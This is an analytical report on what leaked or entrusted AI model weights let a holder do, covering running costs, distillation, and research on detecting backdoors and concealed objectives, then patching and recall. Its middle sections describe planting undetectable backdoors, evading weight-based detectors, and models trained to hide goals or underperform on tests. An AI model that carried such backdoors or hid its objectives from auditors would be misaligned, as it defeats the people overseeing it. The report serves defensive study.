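This difference is smaller when the leaked source code is more complete. In September 2020, code for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 appeared online. A hobbyist known as NTDEV compiled much of it within days and got Server 2003 to run after supplying missing parts. This shows that someone with skill and patience can build a working product from a full set of source files.

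The result was of little practical use, however, because anyone who wanted to run those systems could already buy or pirate the finished version. This is a less obvious reason source leaks tend to be milder. Vendors of ordinary software have usually sold the working product already, so leaked source code adds only knowledge and the ability to make changes, whereas the developer of a closed model has withheld the working product itself.

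### What the holder still has to supply

A 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 is an easy case, because it fits on hardware that an enthusiast might own. Leading models are much larger. They run on accelerators, chips designed for the multiplications that AI models need, and a fast setup keeps the whole set of weights in the accelerators' memory. A rough formula is:

memory needed = size of the weights × 1.2

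The extra fifth is a rule of thumb for working memory, which in practice grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Nvidia's H200, a widely used accelerator, has 141 GB of memory. For a model with a trillion parameters, the formula gives:

| Bits per parameter | Weights | With working memory | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 500 GB | 600 GB | 5 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | 9 |
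| 16 | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | 18 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits and some at higher precision, so the files take up roughly 600 GB. Running the model also requires working memory, which brings the total to 720 GB and requires six H200 chips. These chips normally come eight to a server, so one server can run the model.

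In January 2026 Amazon's cloud business raised its price for reserved time on a server with eight H200s to $39.80 an hour in most regions. At that price, running the model continuously would cost about $950 a day, or $350,000 a year, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a $200 million development budget. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a company, a government or a successful criminal group easily could. Developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes, but even a model five times as large would cost under $2 million a year to run if the cost rose in proportion to size. Renting the machines would also leave records with the cloud company, which might deter a thief more than the price.

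A patient user could run Kimi K2.5 on a server with no accelerators, as long as its ordinary memory could hold the whole model. The model has a "mixture of experts" design, so it uses only about 32 billion of its parameters to produce each token. At 4 bits each, those parameters take up 16 GB. A server whose memory can deliver 400 GB a second could read them 25 times a second, and so produce at most 25 tokens a second. The real speed would be lower, but still usable for one person.

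The weights contain the model's capability, but the supply of accelerators limits how much the holder can use it, so hardware matters more for large-scale use. A model on a single server can help one group plan an attack. Running thousands of copies at once, for example to talk with a huge number of fraud victims, takes far more machines.

#### Code that matches the model

The holder also needs inference code that performs the same calculation as the developer's. This was simple for the leaked Mistral model because it used the architecture of Llama 2, which free programs already supported. A closed model with a new architecture would be harder to run. RAND expects the structure of the weights to reveal much of the design, because the names and dimensions of the tables of weights show how the parts fit together. But some settings don't affect the size of any table, and the model may run badly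 if the holder gets one of them wrong.

Nexesenex's tests include an example. Llama models use a setting called the rotary base frequency to track each token's position in a text. Llama 2 normally sets it to 10,000, but the leaked model used 1,000,000. Nexesenex tried several values and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sample of text better. On a sample from Wikipedia, the smallest leaked file had a perplexity of 4.65 with the right value and 5.34 with the usual Llama 2 value.

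The wrong setting made the model noticeably worse without breaking it, and a few trials were enough to find the best value. In this case the file format also records the setting, so nobody had to guess. A thief with raw weights and an unfamiliar design might have dozens of such choices to work out, and getting some of them wrong could stop the model from producing sensible text at all. That could delay a skilled team but is unlikely to stop it, because the team can check after each trial whether the last change helped.

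Stolen inference code would remove even this delay. The weights that leaked in 2024 and the code that TeamPCP advertised in 2026 came from different systems, so they may not work together. But losing both the weights and the code for the same system is worse than the two losses taken separately. This is a reason to keep the code for running a closed model apart from copies of its weights where the arrangement allows it, although a customer who runs the model independently needs both.

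#### Tools and instructions

GitHub's argument that weights are only part of a system applies most strongly to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent needs a surrounding program, often called a harness, to choose what the model sees, run its commands and return the results. It also needs written instructions for using the tools. Someone with a leading model's weights but only a basic chat program may get much less out of the model than a paying customer does.

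In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of Claude Code, its coding agent. Botmonster Tech's *The Claude Code source leak* (2026) counted 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files, which Anthropic had included in an update because of a mistake in one configuration file. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) also attributed the leak to a packaging error. According to Botmonster Tech, users made thousands of copies within hours, and a project that rewrote the program in other languages became the fastest-growing in GitHub's history.

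The leak exposed code but not Claude's weights. Readers could learn how Anthropic directs its model and adapt the design for another, but they still needed a model to produce the answers. Someone who had stolen weights but lacked a good harness, the software that surrounds a model, would have found the same code considerably helpful. If good harnesses are already public, developers can't count on the lack of one to protect leaked weights for long.

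Because of these limits, weights are not quite capability "ready to run", but they come close for a holder with money, engineers and a model of a familiar design. The holder of an entrusted copy normally has all three, since the developer or a contractor will have set the model up on the customer's machines. A thief who takes only the file has more work to do, but far less than someone training a comparable model.

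### Capability can spread without the file

Outsiders can also acquire a model's capability through its answers. Distillation means training a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. An engineer sends the teacher a large set of questions, discards poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student has its own weights, and its architecture can be quite different from the teacher's.

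Days after the LLaMA leak, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them to make a chatbot called Alpaca. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. OpenAI's weights never left the company's machines, yet some of its model's skill at following instructions ended up in a model that people could run at home.

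By 2026 companies were doing this on a much larger scale. In February of that year, Anthropic said three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are one company's figures about its competitors, and they count exchanges rather than the ability gained from them. That ability is much harder to measure, particularly because all three companies could train strong models without Claude.

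Distillation weakens the claim that the weights *are* the capability, since someone can acquire part of the capability without them, but the weights are still just as worth guarding. A student model learns only from the answers its owner thought to collect, and is likely to be weaker than the teacher model on everything else. The owner also needs a reasonably good model to start from and has to pay for the training. Someone who copies the weights gets every ability the model has, including ones nobody has discovered yet.

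The holder of an entrusted copy is especially well placed to distil it. Anthropic could count the exchanges with Claude because they passed through its own machines. A customer that runs the model on its own machines can generate answers continuously without the developer seeing them. If the customer controls the inference code, it can also record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, and a student model learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen words alone. Hardware that stops the customer from copying the weights would not by itself stop any of this, because the customer is paying to generate answers.

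### Attack software as the closer precedent

Attack software is a better guide to what happens when weights leak than product code such as Windows or Mistral's repositories. TeamPCP, which was trying to sell Mistral's code, also published the source code of the malware it had used in its attacks. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, reported that other criminals adopted the malware shortly afterwards. They already had the ordinary computers and internet connection it required, as well as targets to attack, so they didn't need TeamPCP's data, customers or servers.

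The US National Security Agency learned a similar lesson with EternalBlue, a tool that broke into Windows computers through a flaw in the way they share files. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, which gave others a capability that the agency had kept to itself for years. In May, attackers used it in WannaCry, which spread to more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The US and British governments later identified the attackers as North Korean.

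The comparison has limits. EternalBlue depended on one flaw, and Microsoft had released a fix before the leak, so the tool worked only on computers whose owners hadn't installed it. A leaked copy of a capable model is useful for longer and for more purposes because it doesn't depend on a single flaw. But WannaCry could spread between machines without help, whereas a large model needs expensive hardware and usually somebody to set it to work. Most uses of a model are also harmless, which isn't true of a tool made for breaking into computers.

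Cobalt Strike is a closer comparison than these two leaks, neither of which began with a copy entrusted to a customer. It is a commercial program that security teams use to imitate an intruder on their own networks, and its developer checks buyers before selling it to them. Criminals have nevertheless used pirated copies for years, including in ransomware attacks, in which they lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The pirated copies did the same job as paid ones, so checking buyers did not keep the capability from criminals.

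## What an outsider can learn by inspecting weights

Governments that read Windows source code mainly want to know that it hides nothing, and a ministry with a copy of a closed model would want the same assurance. In one way the ministry is better placed than a visitor to a Transparency Center, because it can run the model as often as it likes and examine every weight. Experiments up to late 2026 suggest that this access helps people find some kinds of hidden behaviour, but it doesn't let them conclude that a model has none.

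### A line of code and a single weight

Suppose a programmer hides a master password in a login program. A line in the source code compares what the user typed with a fixed string and grants access if they match. A reviewer who reads that line can tell what it does without running the program. She can also search for every line that uses the string, delete those lines and confirm that the password no longer works.

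A single weight has no specific task of its own. A language model processes text in stages called layers, and a typical weight multiplies one value within a layer. The model adds the product to thousands of others and passes the sum on. The model uses the weight the same way whether the text is about tax law or football, and the weight's effect depends on the values it multiplies, which depend on the weights in earlier layers. An inspector can follow the arithmetic exactly and still not know what the weight is for.

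Researchers can trace a backdoor through a model if they already know the trigger, the input that activates it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) does this for Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a harmless backdoor that switches the model from English to French when it reads a nine-token Latin phrase. About ten attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text, recognised the phrase. They were spread over four layers, and none accounted for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which covers Gaperon models of three sizes, reports that the heads involved overlap substantially with those that handle ordinary French and German.

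An inspector looking for an equivalent of the master-password line would therefore not find one. The backdoor is spread across many parts, at least some of which serve a legitimate purpose.

### What interpretability tools recover

Because interpretability researchers can learn so little from single weights, they mostly study activations, the intermediate values a model computes while processing a particular text.

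A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise one thing from a model's activations. Probes have worked very well on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes detected when such a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Some of these probes worked despite being trained on examples unrelated to the trigger. A customer with its own copy of the model could run a probe like this continuously. It would detect when the backdoor activated, but it wouldn't show an inspector in advance what the trigger was.

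A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. People can name many of these features, such as "French text" or "computer code". In *LLM Forensics* (2026), such features separated prompts with a language-switching trigger from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control what the model did next, and researchers had to switch off other features to suppress the behaviour.

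That study began with a known trigger, which an inspector doesn't have. In 2019 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced TrojAI, a research programme that looked at the harder case, in which the trigger is unknown. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that sparse autoencoders show promise but can struggle to isolate a backdoor's features without labelled examples of it. As of 2026, interpretability tools are much better for investigating a suspected problem than for finding an unsuspected one.

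### Backdoors that nobody can find

For some models, better tools would not help an outsider find a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this and illustrates it with a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it make a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model will approve it.

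One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a component to the model that checks the input for a valid signature and overrides the model's decision when it finds one. Testers without the key have practically no chance of finding such an input. The construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but someone with the weights might notice the extra component, which the researchers did not try to disguise.

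Their other construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model called random Fourier features, which calculates:

decision = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ))

Here *x* is the loan application, written as a list of numbers. Before training, the trainer draws the lists *g*ᵢ and the numbers *b*ᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ is the result of multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure on the same data but draws random numbers with a faint pattern tied to a secret list. Adding that list to an application shifts the cosines by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of the terms and therefore of their sum, so a rejection becomes an approval.

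An inspector would have to tell these doctored numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an efficient way to do this would also solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers assume that this problem cannot be solved efficiently and have built encryption on that assumption. The proof holds only if the lattice problem is that hard, the inspector has limited computing time, and the trainer controls the random draws.

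The result also depends on the type of model. The loan classifier has one hidden layer, and its random numbers stay fixed once drawn, whereas a language model has dozens of layers and training adjusts nearly all of their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues called their result a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly than those made with the key. Their own construction avoids this weakness and works for deep networks. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor barely better than by guessing. But the first layer must consist of random numbers that training doesn't change,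 the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. The backdoor is also narrower, since it only makes two different inputs produce almost the same output.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, on the assumption that even honest developers scramble their models with a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical.

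Under the theory's assumptions, no efficient procedure can certify every model that an untrusted party might deliver. The theory doesn't show that anyone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a language model by training it in the usual way, and there is a proof that suggests otherwise.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who works only by poisoning, which means adding training examples that pair trigger inputs with bad responses. The argument is short:

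1. The attacker has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and labels a number of examples with it.
2. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples.
3. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.
4. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

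Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction of the rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard secret.

Kaneko's proof is less reassuring for a ministry than it looks. The defender in the proof already has examples of triggers, whereas an inspector usually has none, and the defender's task is to reconstruct a rule rather than detect that one exists. The proof also covers only attackers who are limited to poisoning, such as an outsider who slips bad examples into the training data. A ministry that distrusts the developer is worried about someone who can also choose the random numbers and edit the weights directly.

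Another response is to disable a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is possible for some tasks, depending on the mathematical properties of the correct answers. It is hard to see how to apply the result to drafting letters or writing software, where many answers may be correct.

### Backdoors that scanners do find

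Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are much cruder than the ones in these proofs, and some tools catch them regularly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three traits of poisoned models. They tend to repeat fragments of the data that planted the backdoor, often including the trigger. When the trigger appears in a prompt, their attention concentrates on it almost regardless of the other text, and their output becomes far more predictable. They also respond to incomplete versions of the trigger, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

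The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a conversation, which leads the model to reproduce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious strings, tries them in prompts and ranks them by how strongly the model reacts. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer with a copy can use it but an API user can't.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 13.

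How much should a clean scan reassure a ministry? If *q* is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, *m* the share of backdoors that the scanner misses and *c* the share of clean models that it passes, then:

chance of a backdoor after a clean scan = *qm* ÷ (*qm* + (1 − *q*)*c*)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance a model has a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 1.3 per cent. That would be a useful result from an inexpensive test. But the miss rate comes from backdoors that always produce the same response, which a developer trying to hide one would have good reason to avoid. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when the response varies, as with a model that writes insecure code, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor entirely.

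A trigger also doesn't have to be a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. To check whether such a model leaks its trigger, researchers had it generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. More samples might have turned up more, but this is a weak signal for finding a trigger.

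#### Reading the numbers without running the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, came closest to reading a backdoor directly from the weights. The method subtracts a trusted base model's weights from those of a suspect model fine-tuned from it, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is almost useless by itself because all fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens, so Khilar compared each token's score with its usual score in several clean fine-tuned models. In one model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" stood out most among the 49,152 tokens.

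The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. A related test flagged none of six clean models. However, it failed completely when Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the score low, and those backdoors worked as well as before.

A more basic problem is that checking an entrusted copy by comparison requires a trusted base model. Someone who downloads a modified version of a well-known open-weight model can get the original and compare the two. A ministry that receives a closed model has only what the developer gives it, and if the model has a backdoor, an earlier version from the same developer may contain it too.

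Detection from weights alone also becomes less reliable as models grow. Khilar cites a study in which its AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. Reese and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after years of competitions between detection teams. Weight analysis was quick and worked best on small models with plenty of reference models for comparison, but it performed badly on large ones. Trigger inversion, which works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor, held up better but required much more computation. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem, and models with more than 7 billion parameters were largely outside the programme's scope.

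TrojAI also ran into false alarms caused by weaknesses that nobody had planted. Clean models pick up shortcuts from their training data, such as predicting a cow wherever there is grass, and an attacker can exploit these shortcuts much like a deliberate trigger. An inspector who finds one can't easily tell whether someone put it there on purpose. Source code reviewers have a similar problem with suspicious-looking bugs, but they can read the surrounding code and the record of who changed it.

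Backdoors are also hard to find in language models. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, in which the defender knows the attacker's goal but not the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which seems to be a summary of the same project, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. People looking for backdoors were likely to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

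### Searching for a planted objective

A backdoor changes a model's behaviour only when a trigger is present, but a developer could also give a model a lasting tendency, such as favouring one country's interests, and train it not to reveal this. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover such a tendency. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the systems that grade AI answers, and to conceal this aim. Then they asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate.

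*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the team that failed had only API access. This is encouraging evidence for giving auditors more access, but it comes from four teams and one model. It also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the unsuccessful team had neither. *AuditBench* also mentions a 2025 experiment by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which auditors with only black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and read outputs, failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

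AuditBench makes this kind of experiment repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and most rarely disclosed it when asked. The agent questioned each model, using one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous rule. The benchmark gives no false-alarm rate because every model had a hidden behaviour.

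| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model had to use for its answer | 51.6% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, did worse than the best prompting tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points, partly because noisy results led the agent away from questions that would have worked. In one case, sparse autoencoders raised the detection of a model's bias against AI regulation from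 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, but two of the prompting tools reached 15.

A copy of the weights is useful even to an outsider who only prompts the model. The best prompting tools give the model text without the usual conversation format, or write the start of its answer for it. A hosted service can block both techniques, but a customer who controls the inference code can always use them. An auditor may therefore learn more from running the model freely than from studying its activations.

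Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning leaves compact traces, so a behaviour that developed gradually during the main training could be harder to find. However, their agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably do better.

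### The case for showing auditors more than answers

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the general argument for white-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A black-box auditor can show that a failure exists by producing it, but can't rule one out because there are too many possible inputs to test. The results also depend heavily on which questions the auditor thought to ask.

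With white-box access, auditors can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input push the model towards a failure. They can alter the activations directly to look for failures that are hard to trigger through text, and fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability remains beneath the safeguards. They can sometimes also collect evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. If a classifier trained on the model's activations can't tell whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be treating the two differently. This evidence is only suggestive, because a better classifier might succeed.

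The AuditBench results came two years later and don't contradict this argument, since a white-box auditor can also use every black-box method. But they suggest that the extra methods were less useful in practice than Casper and colleagues hoped, at least to an AI agent with limited skill in using them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it has the advantage of letting the auditor observe what the system actually does. A harmful answer is direct evidence of a problem, whereas an explanation based on activations may turn out to be wrong.

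Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, meaning the training data, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results. Outside researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked, and searching the data can also reveal poisoned examples. Documentation shows where the developer took shortcuts and how it tried to fix known faults, so auditors can concentrate on whatever the developer didn't test. These records also help auditors trace any faults they find to someone's decision.

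For a government used to reading source code, the closest equivalent may be inspecting the training data and records. Source code contains the product's design, and it is what a programmer would change to add a backdoor. Weights are the result of a training process, and most of the evidence about that process is in data and records that the weights file leaves out. But the training data for a large model is far too long to read in full, so auditors have to search it, which works best when they already know roughly what they are looking for. A dishonest developer could also hand over an edited version of the data.

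Casper and colleagues describe ways to run white-box tests remotely or on the developer's premises. Inspection is therefore a good reason to give outsiders access to weights, but a rather weak reason to put the weights on their machines.

### What code review misses

A fair comparison with weights has to account for the limits of code review. Serious flaws can go unnoticed for years in readable code. Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the internet relied on, yet it contained the Heartbleed bug for about two years before researchers reported it in April 2014. The bug let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Windows has tens of millions of lines of code, and a few visiting specialists can study only a small part of them closely.

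Reviewers also have to know that the code they read is the code that runs. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into programs whose source code looks clean. In a similar but real attack in 2024, someone who had spent years gaining the trust of the project behind xz, a free compression tool, hid a backdoor in its released packages. Part of the attack was in files that looked like test data, and the script that activated it was missing from the public source repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor because logins on his machine were taking half a second too long.

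The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which the vendor sets up its tools so that everyone who compiles the same source gets the same program, bit for bit. Independent parties then compile the source and compare their results with the vendor's version.

Weights are easier than source code to match to what is actually running, because nobody compiles them. An inspector can run the file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if even one bit of the file did. If the file on the production server has the same hash, it is the same file. A customer who uses a model through an API can't make this check, and the developer could replace the model without telling anyone. An entrusted copy removes that uncertainty, which helps a ministry that has spent months testing one version.

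The hash covers only the file. Rounding the weights to fewer bits changes the hash and may slightly change the model's behaviour. The inference code, the instructions given to the model and the machine it runs on need separate checks. The hash of the file on disk would not reveal changes made to the model while it is running. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports a warning from the security company Eclypsium that intruders who control a server's firmware or drivers could make such changes, for example to make the model write less secure code.

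A matching hash also does not show that the model is safe. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) summarises guidance from Microsoft and Nvidia, which advise companies to confirm a model's origin with a cryptographic signature and then test its behaviour, because neither check can replace the other. Markovic also describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor into a small open-weight model. When the model was working as a coding agent and encountered the trigger, it handed over the project's passwords and keys. If a developer had planted that backdoor before signing the file, the signature would still have been valid.

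A reproducible build for weights would mean repeating the training and getting the same numbers, which is impractical for a leading model. A developer could instead provide a cryptographic proof of how it trained the model, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this might not be enough. In their lattice-based construction, the dishonest trainer ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampered only with the random numbers. The inspector would therefore have to supply those numbers or verify how the developer drew them. Producing the proof would also take considerably more computation than the training.

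## Whether a leaked or isolated copy can be repaired or recalled

A ministry that finds a fault in its copy of a model will want the developer to fix it. A developer that has lost a copy would like to fix or retrieve that one too, whatever its new holder thinks. People tend to call all of this "patching", but it covers three quite different jobs:

- **Updating:** repairing a copy whose holder wants the repair.
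- **Forced repair:** changing a copy whose holder would rather keep it as it is.
- **Recall:** getting a copy back, or making it unusable.

Nobody can force a repair on leaked weights or be sure of recalling them, which is what the usual complaint that they can't be patched is about. The same is true of a stolen copy of the Windows source code. Software companies stay in business despite this because being able to update their software is usually enough.

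### Why updating is usually enough for code

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in updates to a network-management program from the US company SolarWinds. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft was among the customers that had installed the program. On 31 December Microsoft (2020) reported that someone had used one of its internal accounts to view source code in a number of repositories. The account had no permission to change code, and Microsoft found that nobody had changed any.

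The intruders saw small parts of the code for Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), Exchange (its email server) and Intune (its tool for managing company devices), according to Redmondmag's *Solorigate Attackers Saw Microsoft Code* (2021). They were looking for secrets that programmers sometimes leave in code, such as passwords and keys, but Microsoft said the code contained none.

Microsoft explained its calm by saying that it doesn't rely on secret source code to keep its products secure. It lets its staff read code widely and plans its defences on the assumption that attackers know the code too. A company in that position has good reason to play down a break-in, and SC Media pointed out that stolen code can contain encryption keys or show an attacker where a system is weak. But the vendor can remedy both problems without the thief's cooperation, by replacing the keys or by fixing the weak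 points and sending customers the update.

Patching works after a source code leak because stolen code mostly does harm through other people's machines. An attacker studies the Exchange code to break into somebody's Exchange server. Once the server's owner installs the fix, what the attacker learned is out of date, even though the stolen file hasn't changed. Stolen weights do most of their harm from the thief's own machine, so the developer can update every honest customer's copy and the thief's copy will still work as well as before.

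Leaked weights behave much like leaked code only when a thief uses them to attack honest customers' copies. Anyone with the weights can calculate strings of characters that get around the model's safeguards. Updating the customers' copies helps, because the strings may not work on a retrained model.

Updating also has to be quick. Attackers can find a flaw by studying its published fix, and AI has shortened the time they need to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 report in which a model called GLM 5.3 developed working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. Customers who update slowly, as isolated ones tend to, therefore take a bigger risk with their ordinary software than they did a few years ago.

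### Updating a model that the developer can't reach

If customers use a model through an API, the developer can repair it on its own machines by adding a filter, rewriting the standing instructions or swapping in new weights. Every customer gets the repaired version with the next request. Repairing an isolated copy takes longer, and a lawsuit over the US military's use of Anthropic's model Claude has produced an unusually detailed account of why.

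In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users that the Pentagon has used since March 2025. Once Anthropic supplies a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it has no further role in the deployment. It can't access, alter or shut down the model, and the model can't change by itself. These facts come from Anthropic's evidence, which the government didn't rebut.

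The first delay in repairing an isolated copy is finding out that something is wrong. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, so it depends on the customer to notice a fault and describe it. An ordinary agency can do this easily enough. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. An intelligence agency, however, might not be allowed to show Anthropic the prompt that failed.

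The developer then has to make the repair. A software patch usually replaces a few files, but a new version of Claude, according to the court, replaces the old model completely. Developers of open-weight models often distribute a small file of adjustments to existing weights instead, and a closed developer could do the same. The customer would still have a different model and would have to treat it as one.

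Copying the 600 GB file across the air gap takes 50 minutes at 200 megabytes a second, but testing is likely to take much longer. The Pentagon and its cloud providers run security tests on each new Claude model and evaluate its behaviour before they approve it for use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with baselines and with what people would write. A programmer reviewing a source code patch can see which lines changed and concentrate on whatever depends on them. Model testers can't narrow their checks this way, because an adjustment meant to fix one kind of answer may affect any other.

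All of this makes updating slow, but it works as long as the customer wants the update. The customer can also deal with some faults without changing the weights, for example by adding its own filter while it waits.

| | Stolen source code | Model behind an API | Isolated copy | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating | Protects customers who install the fix | Reaches every customer at once | Works, after transfer and testing | Protects honest customers' copies, but not people the thief targets with the stolen one |
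| Forced repair | No | Yes, since the developer runs the model | No, unless hardware allows it | No |
| Recall | No | Yes, by closing the account | Only if the customer cooperates or hardware allows it | No |

### Holders who prefer the old version

A weights file contains no instructions, so it can't check for updates, contact the developer or delete itself. The inference code could do these things, but a holder can write different inference code. A model trained to stop working after a certain date would have to learn the date from its input text, which the holder controls. The holder could also try to remove the behaviour with further training. Decryption keys that the developer can revoke are more promising, provided the weights never leave the hardware that enforces those keys.

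Software companies have somewhat more influence over unwilling users than AI developers do, because many programs depend on the vendor's servers. A game company can refuse connections from old or pirated copies, but a model can run without connecting to its developer.

Recall has a more basic problem. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so returning one copy doesn't show that no others exist. A thief who hands back a drive may have kept another, and even an honest customer may forget a backup when a contract ends. A contract can require deletion, but the developer then has to trust the customer's word or an auditor's.

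### An outsider with an account

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. The company gave access to about 40 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so that they could strengthen their defences first. A small group in a private chat channel gained unauthorised access to the model on the day of the announcement.

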